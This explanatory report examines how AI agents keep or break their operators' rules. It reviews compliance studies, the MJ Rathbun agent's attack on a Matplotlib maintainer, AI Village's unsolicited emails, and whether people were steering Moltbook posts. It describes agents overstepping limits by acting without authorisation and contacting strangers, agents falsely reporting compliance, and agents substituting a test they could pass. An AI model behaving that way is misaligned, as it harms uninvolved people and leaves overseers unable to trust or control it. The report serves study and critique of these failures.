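*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares coding agents' instruction files with 6,541 changes that the agents made across 268 public repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed some instructions every time and others never, so an operator would learn more from checking each instruction separately than from an overall score.

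Agents may be even worse at following the rules of somebody else's project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four coding agents against open-source communities' rules on AI contributions. Compliance varied for rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but every agent had 0% compliance with the two kinds of rule that required restraint, which the researchers call "Refuse" and "Handoff". Some of these results come from as few as nine runs, so the true rates could be well above zero. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

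### Reading a rule and breaking it anyway

Even an agent that opens the file may not follow it. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. About 28% of the marking criteria checked that the agent had not done something forbidden. The best of 30 configurations, running Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. This standard is strict, and when the researchers allowed one mistake, the scores of the leading models they rescored roughly doubled.

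One of the failures shows that an agent's own checks may not stop it from breaking a rule. A handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a different executive ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it looked for authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead. Ghost's instruction to ask itself whether a post was safe relied on the same kind of check.

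*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. The researchers ran twelve openly available models on 97 workplace scenarios and placed the same rule either in an internal document or in the user's instruction. They also ran each task with and without prompts to keep going until it was done.

With persistence, the share of document rules that the agents broke rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and the share of user-stated rules they broke rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. In 98.3% of the document violations under persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. The share of document rules broken under persistence ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so the choice of model can matter far more for rule-keeping than the lengths in the Moltbook study would suggest.

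An OpenClaw agent's files don't clearly belong to either category, since the software places them directly in the prompt. A community's posting rules are closer to the internal documents, because the agent comes across them while doing another task. The Moltbook checklist, which had agents do "ALL of these steps" in every session, is also a mild form of persistence. Nobody has run this experiment on Moltbook, though it is reasonable to expect an agent to follow its operator's rules better than a forum's.

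The operator can't rely on the agent to report its violations either. Lee and colleagues sampled 20 violations by one model, Gemma 4 26B, and found that it falsely reported compliance in 12. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run they examined ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

### Rules that disappear from the record

An agent can also lose a rule through compaction, the summarising of older parts of a long session, because the summary may leave the rule out. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in view. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of cases. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a part of the prompt that compaction does not change.

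This may help explain Oracle's week without questions. OpenClaw puts SOUL.md in the system prompt, so summaries of old sessions would not have removed the rule. An operator who tells the agent in a chat never to name their employer has much less protection, unless that instruction is also saved in a file that the software loads each time.

Summaries seem especially likely to drop limits on what an agent may do. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026),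 Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round of summarising and 10% after five, even though the prompt asked it to keep them.

Not every violation happens because an agent lost a rule. In the programming test, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) better isolates the effect of losing a rule by comparing summaries with and without the limits. Agents broke none of the limits when the summary preserved them, but broke them in 87% of cases when it left them out. An operator can therefore prevent much of the problem by keeping important limits in text that the software reloads.

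### What a question from the operator can do

Watching an agent may work better if the person also asks it questions. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. The models broke the rule in 38.9% of runs, and in 68.8% when persistence was added. A simulated user who told the agent "I trust you" at each step lowered that rate only slightly, to 65.3%. A user who instead asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, lowered it to 41.7%.

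The questions contained no hint about the rule, so the user did not need to know where the danger was. But the user had to be present at every step, and an agent that wakes every 20 minutes through the night will usually have nobody to question it. Telling the agents to keep notes on the basis for each decision provided part of the benefit without a user, though one model did not improve at all.

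The alternative is to enforce rules outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into such checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks, against 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. This approach suits rules that software can test, like a maximum number of posts per hour. Ghost's rule to post only what is necessary would be harder to enforce this way, because someone or something still has to judge what is necessary.

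## Acts nobody is known to have ordered: the MJ Rathbun article and the AI Village emails

The tests described so far measured whether agents follow written rules. In two incidents from the winter of 2025–26, agents upset strangers by doing things no operator is known to have asked for. One agent published an article attacking a programmer who had turned down its code, and a group of other agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails.

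### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to the library. The account was ten days old, according to a timeline by Longterm Wiki, and belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. The change cut the time for one operation in three files by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second.

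The agent was responding to a request labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026*. Matplotlib's maintainers keep these easy tasks for people learning to contribute. Shambaugh closed the submission, saying the task was "intended for human contributors".

*Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun's own log of the day, records that the agent next used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and his past work on matplotlib. The agent found that the project had accepted at least seven performance improvements from him, one of them a 25% speedup, and concluded that he was a hypocrite for refusing a 36% one. It then wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping, published it on its blog and posted a link under the closed submission. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. By its own account, this took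 two hours.

The log has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. Under next steps, the agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response and document future incidents.

The agent's comparison of the two speedups was irrelevant, because Shambaugh had not objected to the quality of the code. One commenter on Hacker News argued that this misreading was the real fault. Many people approve of calling out hypocrisy, the commenter wrote, so the remedy is to build agents that make fewer mistakes about what happened. But even if Shambaugh had been a hypocrite, the agent would still have had to choose between appealing to the other maintainers and publishing a personal attack. Such an appeal appears in its log only as something to consider later.

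The agent later published an apology but left the article up. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

### What the operator had left to the agent

Six days after the article appeared, the operator posted an anonymous explanation on the agent's blog. Shambaugh quotes much of it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his own blog, The Shamblog. The operator had set up MJ Rathbun as an "autonomous scientific coder" to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software and submit the fixes. They called this "a kind of social experiment".

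The operator also told the agent to create and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, including checking mentions and responding to comments. MJ Rathbun therefore largely set its own timetable, whereas the researchers set the timetable in Wilson and colleagues' Moltbook experiment.

The operator also told the agent to blog frequently, so that the operator could read about its work on the blog instead of getting messages. The blog was therefore the operator's main way of monitoring the agent, and everything on it was already public when the operator read it.

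The operator says their messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md has the agent ask before it posts publicly. MJ Rathbun's copy may not have kept that rule, but repeated replies like this cancel it in practice. If the agent saved any of them in its notes, they would also have made it less likely to ask the next time.

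The operator did set one firm limit on the agent's access by running it on a virtual machine sealed off from the operator's personal data. The agent had "several of its own accounts but none of mine", according to a line from the operator quoted on Hacker News. This protected the operator whatever the agent did, but other people had no similar protection because the agent could publish articles and comment on GitHub without approval. Commenters on Hacker News called this a double standard.

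The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made the companies less likely to notice a problem.

### The character file beside OpenClaw's default

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, and the table compares it with the default text in OpenClaw's documentation. The documentation has included more than one version of the default, so the agent's starting text may have differed slightly from the one shown.

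| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions" | "Have strong opinions", and stop hedging |
| Questions | Look for the answer before asking | The same, and ask only when stuck |
| Opposition | No line | "Don't stand down", and push back against bullying by humans or AI |
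| Criticism | No line | "Call things out" |
| Free speech | No line | "Champion Free Speech" |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions"; when in doubt, ask first | No line |
| Other people's lives | "Remember you're a guest" | No line |
| Privacy | "Private things stay private" | "Don't leak private shit" |
| Other limits | No half-baked replies on messaging services | "Don't be an asshole"; "Everything else is fair game" |
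| Editing the file | The agent may update it and should tell the user | The same |

Much of the file is a ruder version of the default, with added lines on brevity, humour and swearing. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around its safety training, and this file has none. Theahura, a writer he quotes, calls it "a very tame configuration".

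However, the new lines all encourage confrontation, and the missing ones might have made the agent pause before acting in public. The only remaining rule of conduct is "Don't be an asshole". The article broke that rule on almost any reading, but the rule is vague enough that a model has to judge what it covers. If the model treats the closed submission as bullying, "Don't stand down" can make a public attack look like the right response.

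Nobody has tested whether these lines caused the article. A combative file can change how an agent writes, as it did with the Contrarian agent on Moltbook. To show that it leads to personal attacks, someone would have to run many copies of the agent, some with the default file and some with this one, and give them all the same rejection.

### Who wrote the combative lines

The operator may not have written all of this file. They said they could not tell which model had introduced or modified the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed the files had gradually changed there.

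This drift is possible because OpenClaw loads the file into every session. If an agent adds a line after reading a forum thread, the thread soon drops out of its context, but the line stays until somebody removes it. The line can also influence later edits, because a model whose prompt calls for strong opinions is probably more likely to write an even stronger line. Shambaugh describes the process as a random walk that depends on the starting text and the places the agent visits.

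The article appeared eleven days after the GitHub account was created. An agent that starts a session every half hour would run about 530 sessions in that time. If it changed one line of its file in one session out of a hundred, the file would contain about five changes. MJ Rathbun's real schedule and habits are unknown, but a file could change a good deal in eleven days.

The spelling complicates the operator's account. Shambaugh thinks that the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" sound human, partly because of their mistakes, while many of the others match the style of a model. Yet the second, the free-speech line, is one of the two whose origin the operator could not explain. The operator may have written it and forgotten, or may not want to admit it. The agent could also have copied the mistake from something a person had typed, such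 as a chat message.

A version history would have settled the question. Shambaugh had publicly asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

If the operator wrote the file, they gave the agent careless instructions but knew what they were. If the agent rewrote it, the operator had lost track of the agent's instructions as well as what it was producing.

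### Who decided to publish

Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the article or prompted a chatbot to write it. The last two add up to a 25% chance that a person chose to attack him.

His best-known evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. An earlier post on The Shamblog shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article came eight hours into that stretch. To see how much this tells us, compare the first two explanations:

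odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | agent alone) / P(evidence | operator directed it)

An agent working alone would be active around the clock, and so would an agent whose operator had typed "write something about this guy" and left it running. The 59 hours of activity are about equally likely under either explanation, so they hardly affect the choice between the two. They count mainly against the 5% scenario, since one person could not easily keep up that pace for two and a half days. Posting times are more informative when researchers can compare many accounts.

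Shambaugh lists the article's dashes, bold text and short lead-in questions as signs that a model wrote it. These signs don't show whether anyone asked for the article either.

Other evidence about the operator's role is mixed. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble, and there was little reason to expect the article to attract much attention. But the operator was able to message the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and waited six days before coming forward anonymously. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency one to two hours after the story took off on Hacker News, which would have given its creator a motive to stir up controversy, though Shambaugh thinks it was more likely the work of opportunists with no link to the agent.

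The operator denies having ordered the article or read it before publication. Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying, between these two denials, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator presumably meant "did not", since the sentence otherwise contradicts the rest of the account.

The operator and the agent also gave different accounts of what the operator said afterwards. The operator claims that their only response to the negative feedback was "you should act more professional". But in a GitHub comment posted before the operator came forward, the agent wrote that it had been told to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The agent may have made this up, as the same comment confusingly describes it as having deployed itself. Alternatively, the operator may have said more than they admit.

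Sceptics point out that outsiders can't check any of this. Daniel Feenberg wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that we can't call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. On Hacker News, one commenter noted that a person evidently had access to the blog all along, and another suspected that the agent had merely rephrased the operator's remarks. A reader of The Shamblog suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took it personally when the agent was rejected.

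The SOUL.md file is weak evidence on these questions. The agent had published a nearly identical copy in its own post, but both copies appeared on a blog the operator could edit, so they don't independently confirm each other. The session transcripts that OpenClaw keeps would be better evidence, ideally checked against records held by the companies whose models the agent used. Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity on GitHub.

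Whether the operator asked for the attack on Shambaugh matters a lot for the question of control, because an agent that attacked him on request was doing what its operator wanted. Shambaugh argues that the exact answer matters little to the rest of us, since personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way, and for the people targeted he is right.

### Six more days

The operator has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article. In that time it went on submitting code to other projects and writing about its work.

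Shambaugh guesses that when the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. Or the operator may not have been paying attention. The operator rarely sent more than a few words, and Shambaugh takes the article staying up after the apology as a sign that nobody was supervising.

But inattention can't explain all of it. The operator said that the agent, after posting the link, told them about the negative feedback on its matplotlib submission, and that they replied. So they knew something had gone wrong, even if they didn't yet know how widely the story had spread. Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

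### A week of kindness

AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer and Google account, share a group chat and work on goals that the organisers set. The non-profit Sage has run it since April 2025. On 22 December 2025, the organisers gave ten agents a new goal.

Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025) gives the goal as "Do random acts of kindness." The full message to the agents was a paragraph long and is reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The agents were asked to do as many kind acts as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The message did not mention email or limit contact with strangers.

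Within minutes the agents had divided up the work, and several chose thank-you emails. Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 "acts". AI Digest says the agents sent hundreds of emails in all but gives no exact total. Its day-by-day summary was written by a model and carries a warning that it may contain errors.

That summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents had replaced the organisers' test with one they could pass by themselves. They verified acts with a procedure called "Law M", which included looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking the Sent folder. These checks showed that an email had gone out, but the goal required evidence that somebody was glad to receive it.

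### Six minutes on Christmas Day

One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded with a furious public post. Willison downloaded the data behind the Village's public replay page and reconstructed how the email came to be sent.

At 18:37 UTC on 25 December, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's email address. GitHub hides many users' addresses, but anyone can see the address of a code change's author by adding ".patch" to the change's URL. The agent had typed the subject line by 18:39 and the body by 18:42. At 18:43 it clicked Send, saw its Sent folder go from 58 to 59 messages, and announced that the act was complete. It had thanked Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, 15 minutes earlier, and was considering whom to thank next.

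These logs show the goal, the agent's reports as it worked and the time of each step, a record the MJ Rathbun case lacks. Readers can therefore see that Opus itself picked Pike while pursuing a goal that named nobody. The email also named the project and linked to its website, which made the operator easy to find. Even so, Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which makes Claude, because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5".

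The raw logs are also more reliable than the summary. In the summary, complaints from van Rossum and Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, appear at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean Opus had seen complaints before it wrote to Pike. But according to the logs, Opus didn't email van Rossum until 18:28, so the summary's time must be wrong for at least his complaint.

The agent sent the email six minutes after finding the address and needed nobody's approval at any point, so being able to read the logs did not prevent it.

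### The rule that came afterwards

On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The organisers added the same instruction to the agents' prompt. The agents stopped their campaigns and started preparing contributions to open-source projects. According to AI Digest's summary, Binksmith banned submissions and comments on GitHub 37 minutes after his first instruction.

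The first rule had closed one channel but had not changed the agents' goal, so they looked for another way to be kind to strangers. After the second rule, they wrote guides to kindness based on consent and built a prototype website where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the site, and when they got no answer, they wrote handover notes.

Willison first thought the organisers should have cut off the agents' email accounts instead of relying on an instruction, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could register a free account elsewhere, so the organisers needed the instruction anyway. A block by a platform can be harder to get around. During a later goal, GitHub suspended the project's accounts, and the agents could not upload code for a time. AI Digest reports that they queued seventeen bundles of changes on their own machines.

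### Not ordering an act and not being responsible for it

Binksmith didn't ask any agent to write to Pike, and MJ Rathbun's operator may be telling the truth about not ordering the article. But even if neither ordered these acts, both chose their agents' goals, gave them working accounts and let them contact strangers without approval.

It was foreseeable that MJ Rathbun would sooner or later publish something unpleasant about a real person, though nobody could have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular. The operator's best defence is that they could not have seen the article coming, and Shambaugh himself calls it the first of its kind. However, the operator had thought about how the agent might affect others, and concluded that "at worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account", where "PR" means a submitted code change. That might be the worst case for an agent that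 can only submit code, but this one also had a blog, a file full of encouragement to push back, and an operator who told it not to ask.

The Village's organisers had clearer warning. In November they had published a post about four of their agents sending around 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and most of the addresses were invented. Binksmith conceded that they should probably have changed the prompt then, but he thought the kindness emails had wasted very little of people's time. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that he defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Willison objected that the people whose time was taken up had nothing to do with the experiment, and that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision.

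Approving the emails and the article before they went out would have taken the operators little time. Reading 300 short emails at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, in this case spread over several days, and reading MJ Rathbun's article takes about five minutes. Either operator could have required approval only for messages to or about named people and left the rest to the agents.

An operator can rewrite an agent's files, take away its accounts or switch it off, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have done any of these on the first day. The agent wrongly claimed otherwise when it defended itself in the GitHub comment about its guidance. It wrote that a boss can correct or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

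How operators respond after learning what an agent did also matters. Even if an agent published an attack on its own, an operator who learns of it and leaves it online has decided to keep it there. The Village's organisers changed their instructions the day after the email to Pike, and Binksmith explained the delay under his own name. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", after Shambaugh had described the harm in public. The operator remains anonymous, so Shambaugh can't hold them to account by name, whatever a court might decide about liability.

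## Who was steering the agents on Moltbook

The posting times of MJ Rathbun, a single account, could not show whether its operator had ordered the article about Shambaugh. On Moltbook, researchers had tens of thousands of accounts to compare. In February 2026, one researcher claimed that posting times could distinguish agents running on their own from agents that people were prompting, and that people were behind most of the posts that had made the site famous.

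Within days of the launch, agents wrote about being conscious, discussed overthrowing humans and founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a "Book of Molt". *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) collected the reactions. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but later called it a "dumpster fire".

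Others thought that people were controlling the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. But Stewart expected a mixture of human writing, AI writing and a "middle thing", in which a person chose the topic and a model wrote the text.

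That middle category is a narrow form of general instructions. Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, explains in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (2026) that an owner who thinks it would be funny for an agent to found a religion can put the details in SOUL.md. Cohney suspected that Crustafarianism began in a similar way.

Agents can write strange posts without a person telling them to, though. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani's news agency that models learn from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI. An agent told only to post something on Moltbook will therefore tend to write a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Cohney also thinks that agents left alone drift towards cosmic themes, much as an image generator repeatedly asked for a "more awesome" picture of a dog ends up putting the dog in a galaxy. We would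 therefore expect posts about consciousness both from unprompted agents and from owners who want attention.

Academic studies of the posts either did not address this question or did not settle it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the titles of 106,136 English-language posts to sort them into themes, and interpreted the posts as the agents' discourse. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of other messages. Seven templates, including advertisements for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of the total. Copying on this scale looks more like spam than conversation, but it does not show who set it up.

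### The open database and the 17,000 owners

The first hard evidence about people's role came from a security hole. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a misconfigured database that gave outsiders full read and write access to the site's data. The data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million API tokens, the keys a program uses to prove which account it is acting for. 404 Media reported that anyone could use the hole to take control of agents and post whatever they wanted. Gal Nagli, who leads Wiz's research on such exposures, could also edit existing posts.

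While the database was open, a post under an agent's name could have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger. Wiz helped Moltbook secure the database, but owners could still post as their agents by typing the same commands the agents use. Fortune (2026) quotes Nagli as saying that the site could not verify whether an agent was AI or "just a human with a script".

The database also listed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

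The ratio is less informative than it seems. Nagli told CTech that anyone could register agents in a loop, and he had directed his own agent to register a million. If those million are part of the 1.5 million, everyone else averaged about 29 agents each. Most registered agents never posted. Holtz found only 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. A revised version of *The Moltbook Illusion* counts 55,932 authors up to 10 February and identifies 18,651 owner accounts. If the two counts cover the same agents, that is about three authors per owner.

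A high ratio of agents to owners does not show that owners were dictating posts. An owner with 88 agents that each post five times a day would have to write 440 posts a day, which would take more than seven hours at a minute each. Such an owner has almost certainly left the writing to a model or a script. The number of owners shows how many people could have steered the agents, but not how many did or how closely.

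### Measuring how regular an agent is

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to answer that second question from public data. Moltbook's instructions had agents check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments would disturb the rhythm. The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

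CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours, the squared differences from it add up to 2, and the standard deviation is √(2/5), or about 0.63 hours. The CoV is 0.63/4, or about 0.16.

Suppose another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. The mean is 5 hours, the squared differences from the mean add up to 153.68, and the standard deviation is √(153.68/5), or about 5.54 hours. The CoV is about 5.54/5, or 1.11. Dividing by the mean lets us compare agents that post every hour with agents that post once a day.

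Li classed authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. The results changed a good deal between the study's two versions.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | ten days | fourteen days |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
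| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The revised figures have had more attention, but they leave out the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times. Of the remaining accounts, 15.3% looked autonomous, which is about 1,500 accounts, or 2.7% of all those that posted.

The "autonomous" agents also posted more often than the theory predicts. An agent that checks the site every four hours does so six times a day, but the median autonomous agent posted 11.3 times a day. Some may have checked more often or posted more than once per visit. Others may have been ordinary scripts that happened to post at regular intervals.

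### Unattended agents that look human-run

Irregular timing has many causes besides a person typing prompts. The table shows the CoV for five hypothetical agents that nobody touches after setting them up.

| What the unattended agent does | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours without fail | 0 | autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | unclear |
| Posts every hour, but only from 08:00 to 23:00 | 1.29 | human-influenced |
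| Has ten gaps of four hours, then forty of 30 minutes | 1.17 | human-influenced |
| Has twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours | 1.44 | human-influenced |

The second agent decides at each visit whether it has something to say, as Moltbook agents are supposed to do. If it posts with probability p at each visit, independently of earlier visits, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than 75% of its visits. In effect, the method is more likely to classify an agent as autonomous if it posts whether or not it has anything to say.

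The third agent follows the quiet hours suggested in OpenClaw's default files. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would show a similar pattern. In both cases a person affects when the agent posts without choosing what it writes.

The fourth agent follows a change that Moltbook made. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the interval between visits went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. That date is in the middle of the revised study's fourteen days, so an agent that followed both versions of the file perfectly could be classified as human-influenced. The change may also account for some of the drop in the autonomous share, which the revised version partly attributes to authors who looked regular at first and irregular over a longer period. The fifth agent was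 active before and after the site's shutdown.

Errors in the other direction are just as easy to construct. An owner who writes forty posts and schedules one every four hours controls every word, yet the account's CoV is zero. Any scheduling program can keep a steady four-hour rhythm automatically, though the revised version argues that faking one would take sustained effort. It also lists as a limitation that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

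Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their 40-day study, and counted posts and comments together. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 of the 100 were irregular. But the median gap for these agents was under four minutes, and for the most active it was 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so the researchers concluded that the accounts were automated and worked in bursts separated by idle periods.

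This shows that a high CoV is compatible with full automation, though it isn't a replication, because Li left comments out and looked at many more accounts. Even random timing gives a high CoV. If an agent reacts to a stream of other agents' posts and decides on each one independently, the gaps between its responses follow an exponential distribution, which has a CoV of exactly 1, the same value Li uses as the boundary for human influence.

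### Do other signs agree with the timing?

A timing measure is more convincing if accounts with irregular timing also differ in other ways. In the first version they did, and Li took this as validation. The share of agents whose owner had an X account with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular agents to 28.5% among the least regular. Promotional content and signs of completing an assigned task were also slightly more common among less regular agents.

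In the larger dataset, the agreement disappeared. The association between timing and content markers was not statistically significant, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The revised version interprets this as a sign that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the same result would appear if the timing measure had little to do with human influence. The lack of agreement therefore has to count against the method if agreement counts in its favour.

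The problem may instead lie in the content markers. A language model scored the posts, and its scores were not checked against human ratings. The revised version states both that the model scored all the posts and that it scored none of those in the extended dataset. An accompanying note says that the author worked under extreme time pressure, relied extensively on AI tools and could not rule out remaining errors.

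### The shutdown

Without the content markers, the case for the method rests mainly on a natural experiment. Security problems forced Moltbook offline around the end of January. When the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login token. Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The proposed explanation is that owners who were actively prompting their agents noticed the outage and logged them back in, while unattended agents stayed locked out.

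The revised version repeats this explanation but also argues the reverse. It reports that 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous from 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. It attributes the rise to timer-driven agents, which needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before their owners did. Both sets of figures could be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other on whether the reset locked out unattended agents.

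The outage may have created part of the first result. The study's method removes only gaps shorter than a second, so an account that posted before and after the shutdown seems to have a gap of about two days in its record. The last row of the table shows that one such gap is enough to make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. The early returners would then appear irregular because they posted on both sides of the outage. The 47.9% comes from an analysis of separate three-day windows, which would leave out this long gap, and that might explain why it shows the opposite pattern.

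The 36.9% comparison figure is also out of date. It matches the share of irregular authors in the first version, but that share is 54.8% in the revised version. If the 87.7% still holds, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

Even the length of the outage is uncertain. The study gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the revised version are 68 hours apart. If the outage started one day later, on 1 February, it would have lasted 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have had no activity on 2 February, yet the revised version lists 101 comments from four accounts that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a burst of activity around 1–2 February. Without a clear gap in activity, it is hard to tell which agents came back first.

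Even if the accounts with irregular timing did return first, that would be evidence only that their owners were paying attention. An owner who logs an agent back in allows it to post again, but may have no control over what it posts.

### Where the six famous themes began

Li's most noticed finding was that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. For each theme, Li searched for the first post containing certain keywords and looked up the timing of its author's posts.

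| Theme | Timing of the first author | Share of posts before the shutdown, compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5 times as high |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9 times |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5 times |
| Hostility to humans | mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2 times |
| "My human" | not classifiable | 3.9 times |
| Secret languages | not classifiable | 1.6 times |

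Only four of the six first authors had a timing class, and none of those four looked autonomous. Since 15.3% of classified authors looked autonomous, the chance that four picked at random would include none of them is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. In the days just before the shutdown, when only 9.2% looked autonomous, the chance would have been about 68%. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if the famous themes had no special connection with human prompting.

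The keywords were also broad. A post counted as hostile to humans if it included the phrase "humans are", and as being about consciousness if it included the word "existence" or "awareness". The earliest post counted as being about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The account that first used a keyword may have been unrelated to the posts people later shared.

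Some individual cases look like stronger evidence of human steering than the statistics. The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. That sounds like a person's joke or a marketing stunt, though a model trained on many examples of both could also have written it.

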